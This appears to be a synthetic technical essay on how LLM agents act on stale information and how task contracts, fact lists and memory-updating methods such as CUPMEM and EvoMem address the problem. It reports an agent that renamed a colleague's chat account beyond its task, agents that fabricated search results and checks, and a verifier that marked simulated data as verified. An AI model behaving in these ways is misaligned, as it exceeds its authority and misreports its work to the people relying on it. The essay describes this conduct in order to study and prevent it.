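# Keeping LLM agents reliable when their environment changes: memory, tools, checks, checkpoints and permissions

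## How an agent works and how its information goes out of date

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. People use agents to write code, research questions on the web and operate software. This work can take minutes or hours, and sometimes it resumes days later, while the files, prices, accounts and permissions it depends on keep changing. As a result, an agent often acts on information that was correct when the agent read it but has since become false. Keeping an agent reliable means preventing this where possible, detecting it when it happens, and correcting whatever the agent did because of it.

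### The agent loop

On its own, a language model turns one piece of text into another and retains nothing between calls. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a harness, which is ordinary software that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls, stores state and applies rules. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The distinction matters for reliability because a company that rents its model usually cannot change the model but can change the harness.

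The model and the harness work in a loop. The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at the current step: the task, the rules, a description of each available tool and a record of what has happened so far. The model reads the context and writes either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to an airline's booking service with a flight number and a date. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the next round begins. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle as interpreting instructions, selecting actions, observing outcomes and updating the agent's internal state or memory.

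An agent's environment is everything outside itself that it reads or changes, including files, databases, websites, services and people. Some tools, such as a fare search, only read the environment, while others, such as a payment, change it. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents in a simulated smartphone, labels each tool as read or write.

A context has a limited length, so many agents also have a memory, a store of information outside the context. The harness searches this store in later steps or sessions and copies what looks relevant back into the context. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write one step of the loop as

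aₜ ~ π(aₜ | I, oₜ, mₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, I the fixed instructions, oₜ the latest observation and mₜ what the agent retrieved from memory. The model π gives each possible action a probability, and the agent samples its action from that distribution. The formula doesn't include the actual state of the environment, which influences the choice only through oₜ and mₜ, both of which are records of the past. If a fare rises just after the agent reads it, no term in the formula changes, and the model chooses as if the old fare still held.

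The agent can learn that the fare has risen either by reading it again or through a notification that the harness inserts into the context. In *Gaia2*, the harness adds pending notifications just before each call to the model, and a configurable policy determines which events trigger them. No new information enters the context while the model is generating its next action.

### Four kinds of change

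In an invented example, a customer asks a travel company's agent to move her flight to the next day. The harness retrieves her preference for an aisle seat from memory. At 10 a.m. the agent queries the airline's booking service, finds that the change costs 80 euros, and asks the customer for approval. At noon she approves up to 100 euros and tells the agent to charge her card. A minute later, the agent is relying on a year-old preference, a two-hour-old fare, the approval she just gave, and a description of the booking tool that a developer wrote months ago, any of which may be out of date.

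The agent's information may be out of date because the world has changed. For example, the airline raised the price of changing the booking from 80 to 130 euros while the customer was deciding.

An agent's own actions can make its information out of date. Suppose an agent reads a seat map and then reserves seat 14C. The map in its context still shows 14C as free. If the agent fetches the map again, 14C appears as taken. Unless the harness has kept a record of the reservation, the model may attribute it to another passenger and reserve a second seat.

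A tool may have changed. The airline renames the "price" field in its service's replies to "base_price" and starts listing taxes separately. The fare is the same, but the harness looks for a field that no longer exists or reads a number whose meaning has changed.

Finally, the task or the agent's authority may have changed. At five past twelve, the customer writes that she would rather keep her old flight. The fare, the seat and the booking service are still as the agent recorded them, so a payment would go through, but it would be unauthorised.

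*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) groups these changes a little differently. It separates changes in the environment from changes in the agent's own state, and puts updates to models and tools in the second group, together with human overrides. When building a remedy, it helps to treat a renamed field and a withdrawn approval separately, because the evidence of each is in a different place. Repeating the fare search before paying detects only a new price. The agent can find the seat it took in its own log, and can detect a renamed field by comparing the service's reply with the expected format. It can learn of a withdrawn approval only from the customer's messages or from a permission record that the harness keeps up to date.

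A record is stale if it was true when recorded but is no longer true when the agent uses it. Drift is a change in the state or responses of an environment the agent has already learned about.

Stale records are hard to spot because they look like any others. Luo and colleagues point out that outdated knowledge often fails without any overt sign. Its wording still fits the question closely, so a search by similarity of meaning returns it even though it is wrong. Conventional safeguards for stored data help little, so keeping memory correct is a problem of its own. Wang and colleagues note that an integrity check confirms that an item is intact, but an intact item can still be wrong. The customer's aisle-seat preference may sit uncorrupted in the database a month after a knee operation made her want the window.

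### Two senses of alignment

"Alignment" here has the narrower sense of agreement between the parts of one system: what the agent has in memory, what its tools return and accept, and what the checks on its work test for. For example, no matter how capable the model is, the parts are out of alignment if the memory holds a limit of 100 euros, the payment tool works in cents, and the check compares the charge with last week's limit.

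Agreement between an agent's memory, tools and checks is weak evidence that its information is current unless one of them checks the environment again. All three can rely on the same two-hour-old fare and agree even if the fare has since changed. A check that compares the planned payment with the 80 euros in the context will pass, because the planned payment came from the same line of text.

The wider sense, familiar from discussions of AI safety, is agreement between what an AI system does and what people want from it. A failure in the narrow sense can cause a failure in the wider sense without any conflict of goals. An agent that faithfully follows its instructions using false information will do something nobody wanted, such as committing the customer to a 130-euro change because its context still shows a price of 80 euros. An agent can also go beyond its instructions even when its information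 is accurate.

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent exceeded its authority and also acted on a false belief. In a simulated software company, the agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner through the company chat where a certain code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had logged in to the chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", which was outside the task and exceeded its authority. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, which left in its context the false belief that Alex had received the question. It made no other changes outside itself. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply, which was reasonable given that belief. After 22 minutes the run ended with nothing copied and the account still under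 the wrong name.

### How quickly a reading goes stale

How much should an agent trust a two-hour-old fare? The simplest model supposes that a fact changes at random moments, at an average rate of r times per hour, and that each change is independent of the others. Cut the time t since the last reading into n short slices. In each slice the chance of a change is about rt/n, so the chance that no slice contains one is (1 − rt/n)^n. As the slices get shorter this approaches e^(−rt), and the chance that the fact has changed at least once is what remains:

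P(changed) = 1 − e^(−rt)

Cho and Garcia-Molina's *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* applies this formula to a search engine's stored copies of web pages. Like the search engine, an agent holds copies of information that can change without notice, so it has to check the source again.

If the fare changes every 10 hours on average, r is 0.1 per hour, and rt is 0.2 for a reading that is 2 hours old. The chance that the fare has changed since that reading is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. The chance is about 5% after half an hour and 63% after 10 hours. It is not 100% after 10 hours because some 10-hour stretches contain two or three changes and others contain none. The formula can also be used to find how old a reading can be for a given level of risk. A company that will accept at most a 5% chance that the fare has changed when it pays has to fetch the fare again if the last reading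 is more than about half an hour old.

An action that depends on several facts is more exposed than any one of them suggests. If the facts change independently, their rates add up. Let the seat map change every 5 hours on average and the fare every 10: the combined rate is 0.3 per hour, and after 2 hours the chance that at least one of the two has changed is 45%. (Airlines tend to raise fares as seats sell, so the two are not really independent and the true figure would be somewhat lower.)

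All of this assumes a constant rate, and the evidence for that is mixed. Cho and Garcia-Molina report that the assumption describes real pages well, based on more than four months of data from 270 websites. *Modeling Updates of Scholarly Webpages Using Archived Data* (2020) makes the weaker claim that a page's rate may vary but stays roughly constant over short periods. In *Microscale Evolution of Web Pages*, Grimes and O'Brien (2008) fetched 29,000 fast-changing pages every hour for Google. Relatively few of the pages fitted the random model strictly, though only a small portion departed from it significantly. Many pages changed at intervals of exactly 24 hours, and changes were rarer at night and rarer still at weekends.

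When changes follow a timetable, the timetable is a better guide than the average rate to whether an agent's information is still valid. If an airline reprices once a day, at midnight, the average rate is one change in 24 hours, so the formula gives an 8% chance that any two-hour-old fare has changed. But a fare read at 10 a.m. and used at noon is certainly still valid, while one read at 11 p.m. and used at 1 a.m. is certainly out of date.

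The rate is also easy to get wrong. The obvious estimate divides the number of changes seen by the length of time observed. Grimes and O'Brien warn that this undercounts changes when the observer looks too rarely, because several changes between two visits look like one. The example fare changes every 10 hours on average, but someone who recorded it once a day would find a change on about 91% of days and conclude that it changes about every 26 hours. With that rate, the formula gives a 7% risk after two hours instead of 18%.

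The formula suits only one of the four kinds of change, where the world changes by itself. When an agent makes a reservation, it changes the seat map with certainty. A renamed field immediately affects every reading that comes through that tool, however recent the reading is. Nobody has a useful average rate for a particular customer withdrawing a specific approval. In these three cases, the age of the record is a poor guide, and the harness needs a direct check.

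A stale record causes harm only when something relies on it, and terms from dependable computing help distinguish the stages leading to that harm. Wang and colleagues define a fault as a candidate cause of an error, an error as a deviation in the system's state, and a failure as a violation of the service's specification. In the flight example, not rechecking the fare is a fault, the outdated 80 euros in the context is an error, and charging 130 euros when only 100 was approved is a failure.

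### Why fixed tests hid the problem

Froger and colleagues observe that in most benchmarks, the standard task collections developers use to compare agents, the environment changes only when the agent acts. This means that r in the formula is zero, and that only one of the four kinds of change occurs, the agent's own. A fare read at the first step is still correct at the fiftieth, however long the model takes. Time still passes between reading a state and acting on it (the check-to-use gap), but nothing can change during that time. An agent that checks the fare again before paying therefore uses an extra tool call without scoring any higher.

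Pezeshkpour and Hruschka call this the "clean interface" assumption, meaning that the rules are stable, the tools are reliable and there is one explicit goal. They argue that it often leads people to overestimate how ready agents are for real use. Huang and colleagues add that most evaluations use short, isolated tasks, which leave little time for anything to go out of date.

Fixed environments do make scores comparable, because every model faces the same situation. Newer tests in changing environments try to keep scores comparable by scripting the changes. In *Gaia2*, events occur at set times or at set intervals after other events. The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates text, so a slow answer can arrive after the situation has changed. One variant of the test also changes the tools' call formats and makes some calls fail at random.

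## Where failed runs go wrong, and what to settle before a run starts

A failure usually shows up at the last step of a run, as a wrong answer or a payment the customer did not approve, but the false information behind it may have entered much earlier. Wang and colleagues read 95 failed runs from start to finish to find where such information entered. The runs came from six multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task and send each other messages.

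### How faults entered and spread

Of the 95 runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection in which teams of agents answer research questions by browsing websites, reading files and running code. For each run, the annotator identified the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure. The annotator then traced the resulting error through the run, noting where agents reused it, what contradicted it, who tried to correct it and when the failure appeared. Every step named in these records has a reference to the run's log, so readers can check it.

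In the Who&When runs, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came a median of 67% of the run later. In a 50-step run, that would put the fault at step 9 and the visible failure about 33 steps later.

Wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information were the largest group of faults, at 42%. Another 26% were fabrications, in which an agent asserted a fact, a search result or a check without having done the work. Some agents passed a tool a placeholder instead of a real access key, and the tool reported success. In 11% of runs, an agent misread or dropped something it had observed. The rest began in handoffs between agents (8 runs), in tools (7), in defective task descriptions (4) and in an external system (1).

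Some agents never received the real task. In CaptainAgent, a manager agent assembles and briefs a team of specialists. In ten runs, the manager garbled the question or replaced it with another, and the specialists answered the version they were given.

### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. No agent acted on that evidence in 60 of the 68 runs (88%). In 41 of these, the agents never mentioned it, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent responsible for verification noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

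Noticing a problem did not help much either. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and agents retried, replanned or otherwise responded in 34. None of these responses removed the false state completely, and only four removed part of it. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept the belief that caused the problem. In the flight example, if the airline rejects an 80-euro payment because the change now costs 130 euros, an agent that replans this way tries a second card but keeps the old price in its context.

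The sample of 95 runs contains only failures, so it makes agents look worse at recovery than they are. A run in which the agent fully corrected its error would probably have succeeded and been left out. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs of command-line coding agents. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals were about equally common in the two groups (74% of successes, 72% of failures). But agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, and in only 37% of the failed ones before recovery became impossible. Harder tasks may account for some of that difference, because errors were not randomly assigned.

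### When errors start in coding agents

Zhao and colleagues marked three points in each failed run: the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median positions were steps 7, 12 and 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The deciding error tends to come about a quarter of the way through, a little later than in the Villanova University study by Wang and colleagues. Different definitions may explain some of that gap, because Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure, which can come before the deciding one.

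The median gap between the deciding error and the point of no return was one step, and in 39% of runs there was no gap. In one run, an agent tried to enter a code repository at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent took the empty output for success. It then built a whole website in the wrong directory and found out only at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the agent was not in a repository.

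That agent acted on a false premise, an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. False premises were the most common cause of deciding errors (31%), followed by missing knowledge (24%) and neglecting a stated requirement (15%).

These labels are more trustworthy than those in the Villanova study. A language model drafted them, but two people reviewed each failed run and settled every label, with good agreement. The exact shares may not hold for current agents, though, because the models are older, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the 21 combinations of model and harness passed only 19% to 45% of the tasks.

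Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could spot failing runs as they happened. This monitor read only the beginning of each run and judged whether the run had already passed the point of no return. It caught 18% of the runs that had when it was given only the task's name, and 29% when it was given the task's core requirements. For errors where the agent had ignored a requirement, the rate rose from 3% to 22%. False alarms early in successful runs stayed at 2% to 3%. A monitor evidently needs to be told what the agent was supposed to do, but even with that information, this one missed most failing runs.

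### Which controls might have caught the faults

For each of their 95 runs, Wang and colleagues also recorded which kinds of control could have both observed the error and acted on the part of the system it affected. They could count several kinds for the same run, but only one as the most direct.

| Control | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence the agent did not use | 70 (74%) | 11 |
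| Task contract fixed before the run | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule that stops a run making no progress | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Rules applied to each tool call | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests of the result | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Coordination rules between agents | 18 (19%) | 4 |
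| Separating instructions from untrusted data | 4 (4%) | 1 |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1 (1%) | 0 |

Checkpoints come last partly because a saved state cannot show that anything is wrong. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

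All these figures have serious limits, because Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the annotation, with a separate instance for each run, and no human annotated the same runs to measure agreement. Who&When's human labels for the decisive mistake in each run allow one indirect check. Claude's starting point for the failure was within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs. It was earlier than the label in 37 runs and later in 11. The two labels mark slightly different things, so this is only rough support for Claude's annotations.

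The tasks were answering questions and programming in sandboxes, and in 92 of the runs no agent touched a shared or outside system. The sample therefore shows how a false belief survives once an agent has it, but shows little about how often a changing environment produces one. It also contains no payments or other external effects to undo. Wang and colleagues left out the longest logs. Most importantly, "would have reached" is a judgement based on reading the log, and nobody reran the agents with the control in place.

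Experiments on clearer instructions support settling the task first. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 tasks with all the necessary information, then removed or blurred one part at a time, over 20,160 runs with five models and four harnesses. With everything stated, agents completed 77% of runs and complied with the task's restrictions in 99%. When the goal was missing, completion fell to 14%. When the restrictions were missing, compliance fell to 5%, and no run both finished the task and complied. Completion stayed at 78%, so a user who checked only whether the work got done would not notice the drop in compliance. The test environments deliberately offered tools that broke the unstated restrictions, so the drop would probably be smaller where such tools are rarer.

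Explicit requirements help recent models too. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests how models handle conflicting or incomplete preferences. When the instructions spelled out what an answer had to contain, the share of answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that passed the content checks rose from 51% to 94%. The improvement is less complete in code. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a detailed specification cut the average number of failed hidden tests from 21.5 to 11.4 out of 33, but the rate at which models omitted constraints fell only from 76% to 51%.

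### Writing the task contract

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and its context together do not determine which actions the user intends. "Move my flight to the next day" is underspecified because it could mean tomorrow or the day after the original departure, and because it leaves open what the customer will pay.

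Developers cannot count on the agent to ask about ambiguous or missing instructions. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, reviews five cases with ambiguous verbs such as "finalize", and no model pointed out the ambiguity to the user in any of them. For missing restrictions in *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues estimate that giving the agents everything they asked for would have raised compliance only from 5% to 9%.

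A task contract settles such points before the first action. Wang and colleagues write a task specification as

S = (G, I, A, B)

where G is a test of the outcome, I the conditions that must hold, A the set of allowed actions and B the budget. A run completes the task if G is true of the final state. To complete it properly, every action must also belong to A and the conditions in I must hold. Charging 130 euros and moving the flight satisfies G but breaks a condition in I.

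A contract also needs a stop rule for runs that cannot succeed. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a formal framework for limiting what agents consume, includes conditions that end a run whether or not it has succeeded. The rule should also determine what the harness reports when a run is stopped. In 25 of the 58 runs of one system in Who&When, a content filter at the model's provider cut off the agent in charge, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Wang and colleagues found these runs by searching the text of the logs, so the count does not depend on Claude's annotation.

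For the flight example, the contract at noon could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal, as a testable end state | The airline's system shows this customer on a flight on the same route, one day after her original departure, and no longer on the original flight. Her card shows one charge, equal to the airline's price for the change. |
| Conditions | The total, including taxes, is at most 100 euros. Her approval still stands when the payment goes out. Her name, cabin and other bookings stay as they were. |
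| Allowed actions | Read fares, seat maps and this booking; change this booking once; reserve one seat; charge the card on file once; message this customer. |
| Budget | 30 tool calls, ending at 12:15. |
| Stop rule | Finish when the end-state test passes. Ask the customer if the price exceeds 100 euros or the next day is full. Stop if she withdraws. Hand over to staff after three steps without progress or when the budget runs out, and report any change or payment already made. |

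The goal describes a result, not a route to it. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) gives the example of paying an invoice. Changing the payee changes the task, but if a payment route is disabled, the agent only needs a different plan. Similarly, if the airline's website is down and the agent changes the flight through a partner's service, the goal above still applies, but the harness must check that the new route is within the allowed actions.

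It also helps to write down what must not happen. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, expresses contracts as checks that a program can run, including checks for forbidden actions and forbidden end states. Of its 555 tasks, 529 list actions the agent should take, but only 200 include a check on the end state. For live work, end-state checks should probably be more common than lists of actions, since an agent can take the correct actions and still leave the wrong booking behind.

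Conditions and preferences need separate treatment. *Agent Contracts* counts a contract as fulfilled when

Σ wᵢ · 1[φᵢ] ≥ θ

Each φᵢ is a success condition, 1[φᵢ] equals 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is its weight and θ is the pass mark. Suppose moving the flight has a weight of 0.6, staying within the price limit 0.2 and getting an aisle seat 0.2, with a pass mark of 0.8. A run that moves the flight, finds an aisle seat and charges 130 euros would score 0.8 and pass, despite exceeding the price limit. A weighted sum is suitable for choosing among acceptable seats, but the price limit has to be a separate condition that a run must meet to pass.

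A model can draft the contract from the customer's request, but the person with authority over the task should confirm it. The harness then stores the contract outside the context and copies it unchanged into every agent's input, which guards against the garbled briefings in the CaptainAgent runs. The agent may revise its plan freely, but only the customer or the company can change the contract. When the customer writes at 12:05 that she wants her old flight, the harness marks her approval as withdrawn and the stop rule applies.

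### Listing the facts the run relies on

The contract states what should be true at the end. A second document lists what the agent assumes to be true along the way. Each entry needs a source, the time of the last reading, an estimate of how fast the fact changes, and a decision about what to do if it has changed. The flight example needs at least five entries:

| Fact | Source and time | How fast it changes | Before acting, and if it has changed |
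|---|---|---|---|
| The change costs 80 euros | Booking service, 10:00 | Every 10 hours on average | Read it again just before paying. Continue up to 100 euros; above that, ask. |
| The customer approves up to 100 euros | Her message, 12:00 | No useful average; she may withdraw at any moment | Check for new messages before changing or paying for anything. Stop if she has withdrawn. |
| Seat 14C is free | Seat map, 10:00 | Every 5 hours on average, and at once when the agent reserves it | Read the map and the agent's own log again. If another passenger has the seat, choose a different one. |
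| She prefers an aisle seat | Memory, a year ago | Rarely, and without notice | Ask her in the message that requests approval. Use her answer and correct the memory. |
| The "price" field gives the total in euros | Tool description, months ago | When the airline updates its service | Compare each reply with the expected format. Stop before payment if it differs. |

Deciding the response in advance matters because agents handle surprises badly during a run, as the unused evidence in the Villanova study suggests. The approval covers a price of 95 euros, so no further decision is needed. At 130 euros, the harness can block the payment and ask the customer, even if the model would have produced a reason to pay.

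The source column should contain real sources. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a harness that fills its record only from successful calls to tools that read the environment. When an agent changes something, the record stays the same until the agent reads the new state back. Under this rule, an agent could not record a fabricated search result as a fact, because no tool reply would support it. Some facts in the flight list, such as the approval, can't come from a tool, so their source is the customer's message.

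It also helps to record which decisions depend on each fact. Fetching a new value does not repair a plan that the agent built on the old one. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) makes this point about agents that share information. Suppose the agent chose the morning flight because it was 40 euros cheaper than the evening one. If the new morning fare is 95 euros, it is still within the limit, but the morning flight may no longer be the cheaper one. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) recommends recording each decision, along with the facts it depends on, when the agent makes it, so that the agent can revise the decision in time if those facts change.

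The harness has to apply each entry on the list at the right step. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes an agent that was asked again for a booking it had already made. The agent booked a second time, even when a checklist in its context showed the correct state. It did not rebook when the harness gave it an explicit directive about that step. An entry saying "read the fare again before paying" should likewise trigger at the payment step. The harness can then either remind the agent or block the call, depending on how strictly the entry is to be enforced.

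### What a contract cannot do

An agent that follows a wrong contract will reliably do the wrong thing. Suppose the customer meant tomorrow, but the contract specifies the day after her original departure. The agent moves the flight at a good price, the end-state test passes, and she has a ticket for a day she cannot travel. A judge that works from the same contract would approve it too. In an experiment in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), models did worse with a specification from a different task than with none. A careless contract can therefore be more harmful than a vague request, which leaves the agent free to work out what the user wants. The easiest protection is to show the customer the result in concrete terms before the agent acts, for example "Friday 14 May, 09:20, up to 100 euros".

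Open-ended tasks are hard to specify fully for a different reason. If the customer asks for "a relaxing weekend somewhere warm", no database test can show that the agent succeeded, and she may only discover what she wants by seeing options. The contract can still set the spending limit, the allowed actions, the budget and when the agent must show her its proposals. After she picks one, booking it is an ordinary task with a testable end state. Research and design work can be divided the same way, though someone still has to judge the open part.

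The list of facts also helps only with the facts it includes. In *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, a change affected an earlier decision only if the agent had recorded the relevant dependency when it decided. If nobody lists the customer's passport, a rule change that makes it invalid for the new date will not trigger anything. Listing every fact would make each run slow and expensive, so it makes sense to start with facts that could make a permitted action harmful, above all those that payments, messages and deletions depend on.

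## Keeping stored memory correct as the world changes

The contract and the list of facts belong to one run, but the agent's memory carries over to later runs. If the customer mentions a knee operation and the harness doesn't update her stored preference for an aisle seat, every later run will retrieve it. An entry can also become wrong without any message to the agent, for example when the airline redesigns a page the agent has learned to use. Even within a single run, the agent can lose an instruction when the harness shortens a long context.

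### Evidence that overturns a memory without mentioning it

If a user writes "I no longer cycle to work", the harness only has to find the entry about cycling and change it. But people rarely report changes this directly. Suppose a user tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day, and months later asks how to recover from a leg they broke playing basketball. The later message doesn't mention cycling, but it would be a mistake for the assistant to plan this week's commute by bicycle.

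Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict and define it by two conditions. Let v be a belief that an earlier message supported, such as "commutes by bicycle". The first condition is that a new message m, combined with general knowledge K, implies that v no longer holds:

m ⊨_K ¬v

The second condition is that no message since then has openly denied or corrected v. In a direct change, the new message concerns the same attribute as the old belief. For example, a user who once lived in Seattle and now mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment has probably moved. The broken leg causes a knock-on change, because the message concerns health and the outdated belief concerns commuting. Knock-on changes are harder to catch because nothing in either text connects the two. A memory search for "commute" returns the cycling entry and may well miss the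 injury.

The STALE benchmark contains 400 such conflicts on more than 100 everyday topics. A language model drafted them, and human experts reviewed and edited each one. Chao and colleagues placed the two relevant conversations in a history of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words), filled with unrelated conversations that they had screened for anything else bearing on the belief. Each conflict comes with three questions. For the cyclist, they would be:

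- Does the user still commute by cycling?
- Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?
- Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

A good answer to the maintenance question must reject the question's premise. The commute question contains no sign that anything has changed, so the model has to apply the new information unprompted. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time.

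| System | Recognises the change when asked (direct / knock-on) | Rejects the false premise (direct / knock-on) | Applies the change unprompted (direct / knock-on) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
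| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with Zep | 10% / 3% | 0% / 1% | 19% / 3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models that read the whole history, recognised 92% of the direct changes when asked, but rejected only 30% of the questions that assumed the old state still held. A developer who tests an agent's memory with direct questions could therefore be much too confident in it. The newest models in the table date from February and March 2026, so current ones may score higher.

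The premise questions are a strict test. Someone who asks for a bike maintenance plan months after breaking a leg may have recovered, in which case the request is new evidence. An agent about to spend money should usually ask. If the customer requests "my usual aisle seat" after her knee operation, the agent can briefly check that she still wants an aisle seat.

LightMem and Zep are memory frameworks, ready-made software that selects what to store and retrieve. Chao and colleagues tested five such frameworks, all running on GPT-4o-mini, and only LightMem beat the same model reading the history directly. When new evidence arrived, LightMem's search found the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. The old and new entries then both stayed in the store. For the direct questions, a later search ranked the old entry first 88% of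 the time and the new one first 5% of the time. Better search alone would not have been enough, because even when the search returned the new evidence, 99% of the answers to premise questions were wrong.

### Settling conflicts when memory is written

CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, resolves these conflicts as soon as the new evidence arrives. It sorts what it stores about a user into fields such as health or commuting. After each new session, it works in three steps.

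1. A language model extracts anything that may change the user's situation, such as the broken leg.
2. CUPMEM collects the old entries that the change might affect. These include entries in the same field, entries in related fields, and a few that it finds by searching the whole store.
3. A language model gives each of these entries one of four verdicts: keep, stale, replace or unknown.

Later answers may rely only on active entries, though stale entries remain available as history. "Unknown" means that the old value is no longer safe, so the agent must not use it even though nothing has replaced it yet. The customer's seat preference should probably be marked "unknown" after the knee operation, because the operation casts doubt on the aisle seat without showing which seat the customer now wants.

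With CUPMEM, GPT-4o-mini's overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of that gain came from recognising changes and rejecting false premises. On unprompted use, it scored only 32% for direct changes and 43% for knock-on ones, better than GPT-4o-mini alone but well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 71% and 55%. Without the false-premise questions, Gemini's average would be about 72% and CUPMEM's about 64%. The small model may partly explain the weaker results, since even with a correct memory it must still work out what a broken leg means for this week's commute.

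Chao and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the remedy, CUPMEM, and one of the benchmark's three question types rewards blocking false premises, as CUPMEM does. They settled CUPMEM's fields before the evaluation and drew them up separately from the benchmark's list of topics. An independent test would still be useful, especially on conversations not written by a language model.

### Keeping the old versions

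It makes sense to keep old entries and record when they applied, because an old fact can become true again. If the harness deletes the cycling entry after the user's leg injury, it can't restore the entry when the leg has healed in the autumn. The simplest way to record when an entry applied is to give it validity dates, for example "commutes by bicycle, from March to 3 June". The harness can then ignore the entry when answering a query about today but still use it for a query about April.

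Dates are easy to store, but the software still has to work out that the cycling stopped on 3 June. Zep organises memory as a knowledge graph, a network of facts and the links between them, that also represents time. It scored 6.0% on STALE, lower than GPT-4o-mini scored without Zep. A time-aware store evidently does little for implicit conflicts unless the software also recognises when an entry has expired.

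Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoArena*, keep more than dates. Their method, EvoMem, works alongside an existing memory and adds a record, called a patch, whenever an update changes or overwrites something. New facts that leave old ones alone don't need a patch. Each patch has six parts:

p = (τ, C⁻, C⁺, r, z, e)

Here τ is the time, C⁻ and C⁺ are the affected memory before and after the update, r is the reason, z is a short summary and e is the supporting evidence. In the example of the customer's seat, C⁻ is "prefers an aisle seat", C⁺ is "seat preference unknown", r is the knee operation and e is her message. For each new question, the harness retrieves entries from the current memory as usual and adds the patches that best match the question.

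A history also helps when several versions are in use at once. Suppose the airline's own booking service now returns "base_price" without taxes, while a partner's service still returns "price" with taxes included. An agent that overwrites the old rule with the new one will misread the partner's prices. If it records the change as a patch instead, it can see what the old rule was and why it changed.

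The EvoArena benchmark presents tasks in successive versions of the same setting. In one chain of terminal tasks, the agent must always publish a web page on port 8080, but the file path, permissions and deployment method change between versions. Other chains follow real software projects through successive updates, or users whose preferences shift over a long conversation. Across eight models and these three areas, agents without EvoMem solved an average of 39.6% of the individual tasks. They scored highest on the preference questions, averaging 47.3%, but these were multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%. On the terminal tasks, agents solved 43.6% of individual versions but only 21.5% of complete chains.

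EvoMem raised the average by just 1.5 percentage points. On the terminal tasks, all eight models improved, by an average of 2.4 points, and the share of complete chains rose to 27.6%. On the software tasks, the average gain was 0.4 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 each lost more than 2 points. The standard error from chance alone is about 2.4 points for one model on the 441 terminal tasks, so most of the individual gains are weak evidence that EvoMem helps, but the improvement across all eight models is stronger evidence.

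The gains were larger where one would expect a history to help. In one breakdown of the preference questions, accuracy rose by 5.2 points on those that followed a preference over time but fell by 0.9 points on those about which of two competing preferences should win. Three models also broke previously working software less often, in 6.3% of cases instead of 9.1%.

The log of patches only grows, which takes up storage and can also degrade the agent's performance. Luo and colleagues cite research in which unlimited memory growth made agents worse, because errors spread through the store and contaminated later learning. A patch history is probably worth keeping for rules and preferences that may return, but not for every fare the agent has read.

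### Testing old experience against the environment

Many agents remember what happened when they took a certain action in a certain situation. These memories can go out of date without leaving any evidence in a conversation, for example when a website moves a button, so the agent has to try the action again to check them. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) treats each such memory as a hypothesis about how the environment behaves.

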